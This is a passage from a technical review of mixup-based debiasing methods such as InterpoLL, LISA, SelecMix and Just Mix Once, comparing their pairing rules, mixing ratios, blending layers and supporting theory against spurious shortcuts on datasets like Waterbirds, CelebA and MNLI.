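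Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, rank examples by how much closer their representation is to the average of their own class than to that of the other class, then split the training set at the median. The minority share of the low half can therefore be at most twice the overall share, or 10% on Waterbirds. They report a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on minority and majority examples) of 0.74 for this split. This implies that the low half contains about 96% of the minority images but is less than 10% minority, so recall can be as high as InterpoLL's while precision is very low. ProME can tolerate this because it only requires the classifier to perform similarly on both halves, but the low half would be a poor source of partners for blending.

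Their evidence that this ranking beats a ranking by loss is mixed. In one comparison on Waterbirds, this ranking scored 90.3% and the ranking by loss 86.8%, but this ranking used group labels on the training set. In another comparison on the same dataset, the split by loss did better, with 91.6% against 90.3%.

### Mislabelled and poisoned examples

An auxiliary model treats a mislabeled example like a minority example. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the background contradicts the label, so the model's correct prediction of "landbird" counts as an error. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a general problem for methods that search for minority examples.

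Label noise would make even a perfect shortcut detector less accurate. In a two-class dataset of 10,000 examples, with 5% minority examples and 5% wrong labels spread evenly, the detector would flag the 475 minority examples with correct labels, but also 475 majority examples with wrong labels, so its precision would be only 50%. It would miss the 25 minority examples with wrong labels, because their labels agree with the shortcut.

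Mislabelled partners do more damage than hard ones. In the landbird example, both the bird and the background belong to the other class. Blending the image into a waterbird on water reduces both the core and shortcut coordinates to 1 − 2λ, so training on the blend doesn't favour the bird over the background. Korakakis and colleagues report that InterpoLL kept far more of its accuracy than other methods did under 5% label noise, but they don't report how the noise affected the error set.

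Poisoned data pose a related risk. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training images with a trigger pattern and a false label, so that the finished model misclassifies any image containing the trigger. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set in this way. The error set of Just Train Twice included 98.5% of the poisoned Waterbirds images, a higher share than for any real minority group. A second method, which looks for small clusters of representations instead of errors, found the same share. Across their experiments, giving such examples extra weight raised the attacks' success rate by 15 to 97 percentage points.

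They also prove that, under certain assumptions, high loss alone is not enough to distinguish poisoned examples from minority ones. Defences that delete outliers also confuse the two, and in one case removing minority examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 55% to 41%.

These experiments did not include blending. But the attacker had labelled their images as waterbirds, and the error set would have contained about 47 of these images alongside 53 real waterbirds on land. When drawing partners from such a set, InterpoLL would choose the attacker's images almost as often as the real exceptions. It is unclear whether a trigger still works after blending at a weight of one half or less.

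### When there is no minority

If a class has no minority examples, the method has nothing to blend. Giannone and colleagues state that their method cannot work when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, and the same logic applies to InterpoLL. The failure may be easy to miss, because an auxiliary model will usually still get some hard or mislabelled examples wrong. The method would then blend majority examples with each other and leave the shortcut intact. Someone should therefore check a sample of the error set before training, at least to confirm that it contains real minority examples.

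Very few exceptions can be enough. In the portrait experiment with SelecMix, only 0.5% of the training images were minority examples.

The search can also fail when minority examples exist but the network doesn't learn the shortcut first. Garg and colleagues note that their method cannot isolate minority examples whose features are easy to learn. Hwang and colleagues warn that in the worst case SelecMix could make a model rely more on the shortcut, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance whether a given dataset will cause this.

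Korakakis and colleagues tried to test InterpoLL without easy shortcuts by deleting MNLI training pairs with high word overlap labelled "entailment" and pairs with negation labelled "contradiction". This probably created a new shortcut, since no remaining pair with high overlap is labelled "entailment". It also means InterpoLL has no high-overlap partners to draw on in the entailment class. Yet InterpoLL scored 71.9% on HANS, compared with 54.3% for ERM, even though half of the HANS pairs are entailments with high overlap. Blending in minority examples does not easily explain that gain, unless the deletion left enough entailment pairs with moderately high overlap.

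## Choosing the pair, the ratio and the layer

After finding the minority examples, a practitioner has to choose which examples to pair, how much weight to give each one, and at which layer to average them. Published methods differ on all three choices.

### LISA's two pairing rules

LISA pairs examples by one of two rules. The same-class rule joins examples with the same label but different shortcut values, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water. The same-shortcut rule joins examples with different labels but the same shortcut value, such as a landbird and a waterbird both on water. For each batch, LISA uses the same-class rule with probability p_sel and the same-shortcut rule otherwise. It then matches every example in the batch with a random partner that fits the rule, and blends their inputs and labels in a ratio drawn from Beta(2, 2), a bell-shaped distribution centred on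 0.5.

In Waterbirds, both rules always pair a majority example with a minority one, and both stop the background from predicting the label. Suppose again that one coordinate encodes the bird and another the background. A same-class blend varies the background while the bird coordinate and the label stay fixed, whereas a same-shortcut blend keeps the background fixed and varies the bird coordinate and the label together.

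Yao and colleagues recommend the same-class rule when the shortcut has many values or correlates weakly with the label, and the same-shortcut rule when the correlation is strong. These criteria conflict on CivilComments, where the shortcut covers eight demographic identities but Cramér's V is 0.87, as high as on Waterbirds. The strength of the correlation alone would favour the same-shortcut rule, but they set p_sel to 1. They set it to 0.5 on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although the correlation is much weaker on CelebA. Since they chose p_sel by cross-validation, anyone using LISA on new data should probably do the same.

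A control that blended only examples sharing both label and shortcut value reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.2% and 89.3% for LISA. Part of this gap comes from sampling rather than pairing, because LISA draws a batch from every group at each training step and so uses minority examples far more often. With extra weight on small groups, the control reached 87.1% and 87.8%.

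### Same-class and cross-class pairs

Just Mix Once uses only same-class pairs, each with one example from the error set and one from outside it. It blends every training example, whereas InterpoLL leaves minority examples unblended. Giannone and colleagues found that, on Waterbirds, Just Mix Once's pairs gave much higher worst-group accuracy than same-class pairs from randomly chosen groups, with similar average accuracy. Allowing the majority and minority examples in a pair to come from different classes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI.

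SelecMix uses both kinds of pair and picks one kind at random for each batch. Hwang and colleagues tested each kind separately on three datasets with 0.5% minority examples. In Colored MNIST, the label is the handwritten digit and the shortcut is its colour.

| Pairs | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blending | 35.7% | 23.3% | 56.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.5% | 52.8% |
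| Same class, dissimilar shortcut | 58.5% | 37.2% | 66.2% |
| Different class, similar shortcut | 71.2% | 35.2% | 70.3% |
| Both kinds | 70.5% | 38.1% | 71.6% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Hwang and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached. Even so, cross-class pairs did better than same-class pairs on two of the three datasets. With InterpoLL, however, accuracy on HANS fell when Korakakis and colleagues replaced the same-class partners with minority examples from other classes. They suggest that such partners bring irrelevant features into the majority examples.

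The labels may explain the disagreement. In the two-coordinate example, a majority example of the positive class has +1 for both the core feature and the shortcut. A minority example of the negative class has −1 for the core feature but also +1 for the shortcut. Their blend therefore has

core = 1 − 2λ, shortcut = 1

If the blend keeps the majority example's label, the shortcut predicts that label at full strength while the core feature is weakened, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. SelecMix instead gives the blend the minority partner's label and gives that partner at least half the weight. The shortcut then points to the wrong class, so the model can predict the label correctly only from the core feature. Korakakis and colleagues don't say which label their cross-class blends received, but their standard algorithm keeps the majority example's label.

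LISA blends the two labels, and Hwang and colleagues object that the majority example's share still rewards the model for using the shortcut. They compared LISA with SelecMix, using true shortcut labels to choose the pairs. For same-class pairs, where the methods differ only in the mixing ratio, SelecMix scored 67.7% on the portraits and LISA 63.2%. For cross-class pairs, where the methods also differ in the label, SelecMix scored 77.4% and LISA 58.9%. The gap was also wider for cross-class pairs on the other two datasets with 0.5% minority examples, so the label probably matters.

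### The direction of the blend

InterpoLL adds minority features to majority examples. Korakakis and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding majority features to minority examples, and found that accuracy rose on majority examples but fell on minority ones. The worked example predicts this. If 5% of examples are minority examples and only these are blended, with an average λ of 0.25 for the majority partner, their shortcut coordinate moves from −1 to −0.5. The class average rises from 0.90 to

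0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925

and the correlation between shortcut and label rises from 0.90 to about 0.94. The few examples that contradict the shortcut now do so less strongly.

It is less clear whether the majority partner improves minority accuracy. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) compared pairings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% minority examples. Partners could come from any class, and the training loss also gave extra weight to the inferred minority set.

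| Pairs | Accuracy, all test images | Accuracy, minority test images |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 58.8% | 55.3% |
| Random | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| Two majority examples | 35.2% | 29.7% |
| Two minority examples | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| One of each | 63.8% | 63.3% |

On minority test images, blending two minority examples worked as well as blending a minority example with a majority one. Including a majority example helped only on majority test images. Blending two minority examples cannot weaken the shortcut in a majority example, so most of the benefit on minority images here probably came from using minority examples more often or from blending them with one another.

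Morerio and colleagues also ran a control that is missing for InterpoLL, a random split of the training data. With 5% minority examples, their full method scored 50.3% with the random split, 64.6% with the inferred split and 66.3% with the true one, compared with 45.2% for ERM. About a quarter of the true split's gain over ERM therefore required no information about which examples were in the minority.

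Pairing across groups has also helped outside image and text classification. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) applies it to tests that select questions for each examinee. Blending data from biased and balanced examinees worked better than blending data from similar examinees within a group or blending one examinee's own responses.

### The mixing ratio

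The distribution of λ determines how much of the shortcut remains in a same-class blend. In the two-coordinate example, the blend's shortcut coordinate is 1 − 2λ, so its average is 1 − 2E[λ], where E[λ] is the average ratio. Any distribution on [0, 1] that is symmetric around 0.5 has E[λ] = 0.5, which makes the average zero. The same holds in a class with the signs reversed. If every training example enters such a blend, the shortcut coordinate has the same average in both classes and is therefore uncorrelated with the label. The table compares the distributions that the main methods use.

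| Distribution of λ | Used by | Average λ | Average shortcut coordinate | Blends where the shortcut favours the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform(0, 0.5) | InterpoLL | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Uniform(0, 1), or Beta(1, 1) | Just Mix Once | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Beta(2, 2) | LISA | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform(0.5, 1) | SelecMix | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0% |

By this measure, InterpoLL's ratio weakens the shortcut least. Yet it worked best when Korakakis and colleagues compared it on MNLI and HANS with Uniform(0, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours values near 0 and 1. The three alternatives caused a "drastic drop in accuracy". The researchers suggest that these ratios either made majority examples too hard to fit or did not weaken the shortcut enough. The second explanation is unlikely, because all three bring the average shortcut coordinate to zero. Even Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives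 λ below 0.1 in only about 20% of blends, the same share as InterpoLL's Uniform(0, 0.5).

The alternatives all have an average λ of 0.5, so the test doesn't show whether the lower average or the upper limit of 0.5 explains the difference in results. A symmetric ratio can also work on text. In the same paper, LISA scored 72.2% on HANS and ordinary mixup 69.3%, both well above ERM but below InterpoLL.

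Two experiments on images favour giving the minority partner more weight. In the comparison of SelecMix and LISA with same-class pairs, SelecMix's higher minority weight gave better results on all three datasets. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its advantage shrank from 2.8 percentage points with 0.5% minority examples to 0.5 points with 5%. Morerio and colleagues searched over Beta distributions on the same kind of data. Many of the distributions worked reasonably well, but the best leaned slightly towards the minority partner and the worst towards the majority.

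Part of the conflict may arise because both image experiments used true minority labels, whereas InterpoLL infers its minority set. As noted earlier, a mislabelled partner shrinks the blend's core coordinate to 1 − 2λ, so the core feature points to the correct class when λ is below 0.5 and to the wrong one when λ is above it. The limit of 0.5 therefore offers some protection against errors in the split. The tests also measure different things. The portrait test set contains only minority examples, so its score would not reflect a loss of accuracy on majority examples.

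### The ratio in Just Mix Once

Giannone and colleagues first drew the ratio from Beta(1, 1) throughout training. This improved on ERM but did worse than Just Train Twice, so for images they switched to Beta(2, 5) for half of the epochs. They say this favours the region near the minority examples, but their formula uses the sampled value as the minority example's weight. Under Beta(2, 5), that weight would average only 2/7, or about 29%.

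Their results support the formula. One pair of runs on Waterbirds blended input images and also oversampled. In that pair, adding Beta(2, 5) raised accuracy on landbirds on land from 91.9% to 96.3% and on waterbirds on water from 84.9% to 93.3%. Accuracy on each of the two minority groups fell by nearly two points. With true minority labels, replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(2, 5) raised average accuracy from 90.9% to 94.4% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.5% to 86.7%. Majority groups dominate that average, so we would expect this from a ratio that favours the majority.

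The description in the text does fit the GroupJM1 variant, which mixes examples from the highest-loss group in each batch with examples from other groups of the same class. Its formula gives the highest-loss group a weight of one minus the sampled value, which averages 71% with Beta(2, 5). Changing from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 5) in GroupJM1 lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 90.3% and worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 89.3%. Someone reimplementing either method should follow its formula and check which group gets the larger weight.

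The benefit of switching distributions is uncertain. Switching raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.8% to 88.5% with inferred minority examples, but lowered it from 90.5% to 86.6% with true minority labels. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the distribution.

### Learning the ratio

Morerio and colleagues let a small network choose the distribution for each pair. Training proceeds as follows:

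1. The encoder produces representations of a majority image and a minority image.
2. The small network takes both representations and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution.
3. The procedure draws a ratio from this distribution and blends the two input images and their labels.
4. The main network classifies the blend. Its parameters change to lower the loss, while those of the small network change to raise it.

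The small network therefore learns to produce blends that are hard to classify. But it can also raise the loss in a way that has nothing to do with the shortcut. When the partners have different labels, even a perfect prediction for a blended label has a loss of

−λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ)

This is zero when λ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at λ = 0.5, which pushes the small network toward ratios near one half.

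An extra penalty pulls the mixing ratio towards the minority image. Its target for the majority image's average weight is the minority's share of the training set, so with 5% minority examples, the target weights are 5% for the majority image and 95% for the minority image. On Waterbirds, a penalty weight of 0.001 raised accuracy on minority examples from 84.3% without the penalty to 87.7%, but a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered it to 82.3%.

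Learning the ratio worked only slightly better than using a fixed distribution. Accuracy on minority examples rose from 63.3% to 64.6% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, from 87.1% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.6% to 82.1% on CelebA. The standard deviation between runs on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was about 1.1 points. The two versions also used different training losses, so the gains may not come from the learned ratio. A fixed distribution is easier to implement and is probably the better starting point.

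### The layer

SelecMix and the learned-ratio method blend input images. LISA does the same on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another instead of averaging them.

Giannone and colleagues compared layers on Waterbirds, drawing the ratio from Beta(1, 1) each time. Worst-group accuracy was 77.7% when they blended input images, 80.1% at an early layer, 84.7% at the output and 87.8% when they picked a layer at random, as in manifold mixup. The choice of layer changed accuracy by up to ten points, far more than the switch to Beta(2, 5) did with inferred minority examples. The random-layer result also exceeded the 86.7% of Just Train Twice, so the weak early results with Beta(1, 1) may have been due more to the layer than to the ratio. They didn't use a random layer for every dataset, though, and chose an early one for CelebA and the output for MNLI.

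InterpoLL blends at the final layer by default. Korakakis and colleagues tried other layers of BERT-base and found that blending at any layer did better than ERM, with the upper layers giving the highest accuracy on HANS. They attribute the upper layers' advantage to the higher-level features those layers process. Averaging two such features may weaken a shortcut more cleanly than averaging pixels or word-level features.

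There is also an argument for blending at an earlier layer. As noted above, a linear head that relies on the shortcut and on memorised exceptions also fits final-layer blends. Such a head is not guaranteed to fit blends made earlier, because they pass through nonlinear layers and their scores are no longer the average of the partners' scores. This may be one reason random layers did better than the output on Waterbirds. Nobody tested InterpoLL with random layers in these experiments, so that would be a natural variation to try.

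Early blending is harder to set up for text because each BERT layer holds one vector per token, so sentences of different lengths don't line up. An implementation could align the tokens by position or blend only the special token at the start. If it blends only that token, later layers could bring the majority example's features back in from its unblended tokens. Korakakis and colleagues don't specify which approach they used in the layer test.

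They also applied InterpoLL to two other architectures, T5 and GPT-2. T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the output, while GPT-2 has only a decoder. They blended representations at the final layer of each encoder and decoder. Accuracy on minority and out-of-domain tests improved for both models, but they did not compare layers within either one.

### The methods side by side

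The table gives each method's standard settings, with λ as the weight on the minority partner.

| Method | Pair | Ratio λ | Layer | Label of the blend | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Same class, different shortcut value; or the reverse | Beta(2, 2) | Input for images, encoder output for text | Blended | Every training example |
| Just Mix Once | Same class, majority with minority | Beta(1, 1), plus Beta(2, 5) for images | Varies by dataset | Unchanged | Validation set |
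| SelecMix | Same class, dissimilar shortcut; or different class, similar shortcut | Uniform(0.5, 1) | Input | Minority partner's | None for training |
| Learned ratio | Majority with minority, any class | Learned Beta distribution | Input | Blended | None for training |
| InterpoLL | Same class, minority into majority | Uniform(0, 0.5) | Final layer | Unchanged | None for training |

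## What theory predicts about mixing

The theorems discussed here concern methods closely related to InterpoLL, not InterpoLL itself. Some predict that blending weakens a shortcut, while another predicts that it makes a classifier rely on the shortcut more. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in whether the method blends labels as well as inputs and in which feature varies more within a class.

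### Blends as in-between groups

Giannone and colleagues prove that a same-class blend is equivalent to an example from a group that lies between the two originals. They assume that the representation is a product,

h = μ(y) f(c)

where the content μ depends only on the label y, c is the shortcut value, and f turns that value into a vector. They also assume that f is linear, so that averaging two shortcut values and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first. Take a minority example with shortcut value c and a majority example of the same class with value c̄. Both have the same content μ, so

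h_mix = λ μ f(c) + (1 − λ) μ f(c̄)
= μ [λ f(c) + (1 − λ) f(c̄)]
= μ f(λc + (1 − λ)c̄)

If c is 1 for water and 0 for land, mixing 70% of the representation of a landbird on land with 30% of that of a landbird on water gives the representation of a landbird whose background is 30% water. Since the mixing weight λ varies, the network trains on a continuous range of backgrounds.

Linearity costs nothing when the shortcut has only two values, because a straight line passes through any two points. The assumption about content is more demanding, since it treats all landbirds as identical. If the minority bird has content μ₁ and the majority bird μ₂, the same algebra gives

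h_mix = μ_mix f(c_mix) + λ(1 − λ)(μ₁ − μ₂)(f(c) − f(c̄))

where μ_mix and c_mix are the weighted averages of the two contents and the two shortcut values. The extra term is largest at λ = 0.5. It arises because content and shortcut multiply each other. If the encoder stored them in separate coordinates, as in the two-coordinate example, each would average on its own and there would be no extra term.

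For example, suppose that one coordinate measures whether the bird and the background are equally bright. It is the product b × s, where b is +1 for a light bird and −1 for a dark one, and s is defined the same way for the background. A light bird on a light background and a dark bird on a dark background both score +1, so every blend of their representations also scores +1. A medium bird on a medium background (b = s = 0) would score 0. The blend therefore does not correspond to any in-between image, and mixing leaves this coordinate as strong as before.

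Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) raise a similar concern about ordinary mixup and manifold mixup in *FIXED*. Both methods blend class features with domain features, meaning those tied to the source or style of the data, and the two can interfere. Lu and colleagues therefore train the encoder to remove domain information before blending, a step InterpoLL lacks.

Theoretical evidence also suggests that core features and shortcuts interact during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses ordinary training on a task where the core feature is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so the label depends on whether they agree and neither predicts it alone. The shortcut competes with this core feature and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation between shortcut and label is as strong as possible, the shortcut always comes to dominate.

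Exclusive-or tasks also show how blending too early could weaken the core signal more than the shortcut. Two examples of the same class can have core inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Blending them makes both core inputs 1 − 2λ, so their product is (1 − 2λ)². At λ = 0.25, the blend keeps only a quarter of the core signal but half of the shortcut. This would not happen if the network computed the product before blending, which is an argument for blending at the final layer, as InterpoLL does.

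Even when the assumptions hold, blends match an in-between group only on average. In Giannone and colleagues' Gaussian version of the argument, blends are less noisy than real examples, as in the earlier worked example. The theorem also describes only the training data, not the resulting classifier. Giannone and colleagues remark that blending changes the data in much the same way as oversampling, so the theorem gives no reason to expect blending to work better than oversampling.

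### Worst-group error in a Gaussian model

Yao and colleagues prove a result about the error itself. In their model, inputs with label y and shortcut value d follow a normal distribution,

x | y, d ~ N(μ^(y,d), Σ)

There are two labels and two shortcut values, each evenly split, and each of the two minority groups makes up a share α < 1/4 of the data. All four groups have the same covariance Σ, and the difference between the class means, Δ, is the same for both shortcut values. The best linear classifier for either shortcut value on its own therefore has slope Σ⁻¹Δ.

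A method that ignores groups works with the difference between the overall class means, Δ̃, which also contains the shortcut. If s is the difference in means between the two shortcut values, then

Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4α)s

With balanced groups (α = 1/4) the shortcut term disappears. With 5% minority examples, α is 0.025 and 90% of the shortcut difference remains.

The theorem compares LISA with ERM and ordinary mixup, all fitted by least squares to n examples with p coordinates:

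worst-group error of LISA < the smaller of the other two errors + O(p log n / n + p/(αn))

It requires a strong spurious correlation, which Yao and colleagues measure by ξ, the cosine of the angle between Δ and Δ̃. Lengths and angles here are relative to the noise. The smaller ξ is, the more the shortcut distorts the difference between the classes. The condition is

ξ < min(‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖) − Cα

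for some large constant C. They prove a similar result for test data from a domain that never occurs in training, such as a new background.

The proof uses the formula for the least-squares slope, var(x)⁻¹ cov(x, y). Ordinary mixup multiplies the variance and the covariance by the same number, so with unlimited data it has the same slope as ERM. LISA's same-class rule gives both shortcut values the same average weight in each class, so the shortcut term cancels from the covariance, which then points along Δ.

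The conditions exclude some simple cases. If the core feature and the shortcut have separate coordinates with independent noise, ξ equals ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖ exactly, so it can't be smaller and the condition fails. The conclusion still holds there, because the formulas in the proof give LISA the slope Σ⁻¹Δ. The theorem also limits how far apart the classes can be:

‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖‖Δ‖ ≤ E[λ²] / max(var(λ), 1/4)

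For LISA's Beta(2, 2), the right-hand side is 1.2. If ‖Δ‖ and ‖Δ̃‖ are equal, neither can exceed about 0.77. At that distance, even the best classifier for a single background misclassifies about 35% of examples.

A direct calculation does not need these conditions. Suppose the core and shortcut coordinates are each centred on +1 or −1, with noise variance 1 for the core and 0.1 for the shortcut, and that 5% of examples are minority examples. The table shows results for the least-squares classifier trained on unlimited data with a perfect minority split and tested on unblended examples.

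| Training data | Shortcut weight divided by core weight | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM or ordinary mixup | 3.1 | 0.2% | 93.3% | 4.8% |
| InterpoLL's blends | 1.1 | 2.2% | 55.3% | 4.9% |
| LISA's blends, or equal groups without blending | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

InterpoLL falls between the other two. Its average λ of 0.25 leaves part of the shortcut in place, which helps on majority examples and keeps the average error almost unchanged. Yao and colleagues' proof does not cover InterpoLL because it requires λ to be distributed symmetrically around 0.5. In the linear model, a symmetric ratio is far better for minority examples, but Korakakis and colleagues found that symmetric ratios sharply lowered accuracy. The linear model may be too simple to predict the best ratio, since their networks learn their own features and their minority set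 contains errors.

The last row also shows that LISA's advantage over ERM does not depend on blending here, since drawing equally from all four groups removes the shortcut just as well. The theorem compares LISA only with ERM and ordinary mixup, so it doesn't establish whether blending adds anything to resampling.

The error term also limits what the theorem guarantees. Since αn is the number of examples in each minority group, p/(αn) is the number of coordinates per minority example, and it doubles when the minority share halves. ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 coordinates and the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the ratio is about 37. The bound multiplies this ratio by an unknown constant, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the ratio is about 1.5. The guarantee is informative only when minority examples far outnumber coordinates,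 a condition that also rules out the memorisation that makes real networks fail on minority groups.

### Blended labels and low-variance features

Ordinary mixup can increase a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In *For Better or For Worse*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) study logistic regression on inputs with two features. The low-variance feature is nearly constant within each class, like a fixed background, while the high-variance feature differs from one example to the next, like the object in a photograph.

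ERM with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) provably puts at least half of the weight vector's squared length on the high-variance feature if that feature separates the classes by a wider margin than the low-variance feature. With mixup, the weight on the high-variance feature approaches zero as the low-variance feature's variance within each class approaches zero. This holds for any symmetric distribution of the mixing coefficient λ that actually blends examples.

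The blended labels explain the difference. If the label is 70% one class and 30% the other, the loss is lowest when the classifier's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The loss there is 0.61, and a more confident score of 3 raises it to 0.95. With an unblended label, a score of 3 gives a loss of only 0.05, and higher scores lower it further. Blended labels thus give the score an exact target, and a feature that varies within a class, unlike a constant one, moves the score away from it. Chidambaram and Ge prove the same result for label smoothing, which softens the labels without changing the inputs.

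They tested the prediction by planting a shortcut in a single pixel. They took 10,000 training images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 of apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged, so a classifier that had learned only the pixel would fail.

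They then trained logistic regression with 20 strengths each of weight decay, label smoothing and mixup. Test error was high at every setting of mixup and label smoothing, and much lower with any amount of weight decay. The learned weights confirmed that mixup and label smoothing had led the classifier to use the planted pixel almost exclusively.

A two-layer network showed the same pattern when it was trained on handwritten digits with a faint background colour for each class and tested on digits with the colours swapped between classes. Weight decay worked because a classifier needs a large weight to use a shortcut this faint, and weight decay penalises large weights. Chidambaram and Ge note that weight decay succeeds only when the colours are faint, but mixup can fail even when they are not. Weight decay would be little help against a shortcut like the one in Puli and colleagues' experiment,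 which was ten times the size of the core feature.

The theorem does not apply to InterpoLL or Just Mix Once, because their blends keep a single label and the score has no exact target to overshoot. Chidambaram and Ge's result for ERM is more relevant. It also holds for the maximum-margin classifier, the limit of long training described earlier. InterpoLL's blends leave this classifier practically unchanged if the encoder is fixed. Keeping a single label therefore avoids the harm that Chidambaram and Ge describe, but doesn't by itself weaken a shortcut.

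LISA's same-shortcut rule blends labels, but LISA draws both backgrounds equally often, so the background is not constant within a class. The planted pixel, however, matched the label in every training image, so there were no exceptions to blend in, and neither LISA's pairing rules nor InterpoLL could have been used.

### Learning rare features

Other theorems predict that mixup helps a network learn features it would otherwise miss. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) study inputs made of several patches. One patch contains the class's common feature in most examples, but a rare feature in a small share ρ of them. The other patches contain noise and faint traces of either class's common feature. For a dataset of n examples, ρ is proportional to n^(−3/4), which would mean roughly ten rare examples in 10,000.

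A two-layer network trained with ERM provably learns the common features and then memorises the noise in the rare examples. If a fraction ρ of examples have a rare feature, the network's test error is at least ρ/2.01, so it misclassifies about half of new examples with a rare feature. With mixup, the test error falls almost to zero at some point in training.

The gradients show how this works. The network squares each neuron's response, so a training step on a patch x moves the neuron's weights w along x by an amount proportional to w · x. Let v be the common feature and v′ the rare feature of the same class. A patch that contains only v′ moves the weights along v′ in proportion to w · v′, which starts near zero. If the patch contains (1 − λ)v + λv′, the movement along v′ is proportional to

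λ [(1 − λ) w · v + λ w · v′]

The network learns v quickly, so w · v soon becomes large and speeds up the learning of v′. Zou and colleagues list same-class pairs of common and rare examples among those with this effect, and InterpoLL deliberately creates such pairs.

However, the mechanism may not carry over to InterpoLL, because it requires both features to reach the same neuron together, as they do when a method blends inputs or early layers. When a method blends the final layer, the encoder processes the two examples separately, and the update from the minority example is still proportional to w · v′ alone. This is another reason to try blending earlier layers, despite the risk in the exclusive-or example.

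The rare examples in this model are also easier than minority examples in Waterbirds. They contain only faint traces of the wrong class's common feature, so a weakly learned rare feature is enough to classify them. A waterbird on land has a full-strength background that points to the wrong class, so the network must learn the bird well enough to outweigh the background or learn to ignore it.

Zou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using mixup with label weights that differed from the input weights, including weights drawn independently. The gains were similar to or larger than those with matching weights, so they do not depend on an exact match between input and label. However, none of these settings combined blended inputs with unblended labels. The theory also predicts that most of the benefit comes early in training. When they switched mixup off partway through, test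 error was as low as with mixup throughout, or lower. InterpoLL may likewise need blending only in the early epochs, which would be simple to test.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) also proves that mixup, again with blended labels, makes a model learn class-specific features more strongly than ordinary training does.

In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyse mixup with λ fixed at 0.5. In their data model, each class has two features, and every example contains both, one strong and one weak. They count a feature as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after the other feature is deleted. ERM fits all the training data but learns only one feature for almost every class, whereas midpoint mixup learns both.

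If one of the two features is a shortcut, midpoint mixup would thus learn both it and the core feature. To test this, the researchers attached to each training image a second image from a different class, always the same one for a given label. They made one image stronger as the other got weaker, and blanked out the second image at test time. On CIFAR-10, test error was 27.8% with ERM, 22.3% with midpoint mixup and 18.5% with λ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 69.3%, 53.6% and 53.4%.

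This test is milder than Waterbirds because it removes the shortcut instead of reversing it. A network that has learned both features can still use the core feature when the shortcut is missing, but when the shortcut points to the wrong class, the two features favor different classes.

### How blending changes the variation within a class

Variation within each class explains why Mixup failed with the planted pixel but helped with the attached images. The pixel was constant within a class, so a classifier could match the blended labels exactly using the pixel alone. The strength of the attached image varied, but it always added up to 1 with the strength of the original image, so a classifier that uses both features equally has a steadier score than one that uses either alone. Chidambaram and Ge explain the agreement with Zou and colleagues in a similar way, because the common and rare features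 in that model are each fixed within a class and only the noise varies.

The closest theorem for same-class blends with unblended labels is about fairness between classes. In *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup*, Zhong and Tandon (2024) consider a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes with equal variance. The best classifier favours one class by an amount that grows with this variance. Blending within each class reduces the variance, which narrows the gap between the classes' error rates. Their formulas apply the lower variance to test examples too, although real test examples are unblended. Their setup also has no shortcut, and blending partners come from the whole class rather than from a minority group.

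Pairing majority with minority examples also shrinks the shortcut's average but not its spread, an effect this theorem does not include. In the model behind the table above, the shortcut coordinate has a standard deviation within each class of 0.54 and an average size of 0.90, a ratio of 0.60. The core coordinate's ratio is 1.0, so the shortcut is the steadier feature. InterpoLL's blends raise the shortcut's ratio to 1.19 and lower the core feature's to 0.83, which makes the core feature steadier. The shortcut still carries some information about the label, so the classifier in the table reduces its weight without dropping it.

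## Reweighting, resampling and last-layer retraining compared

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, training on equal numbers from all four groups removed the shortcut as completely as LISA's blends did. The case for blending therefore depends on how it compares with simpler remedies on real networks. Most of these remedies change how much each example counts, but one keeps an ordinarily trained encoder and replaces only the classifier head.

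### Reweighting and resampling

Inverse-frequency reweighting multiplies the loss of every example in group g by

w_g = n / (G × n_g)

where n is the number of training examples, n_g the size of the group and G the number of groups. Each group then makes up 1/G of the objective, whatever its size. On Waterbirds, the weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land.

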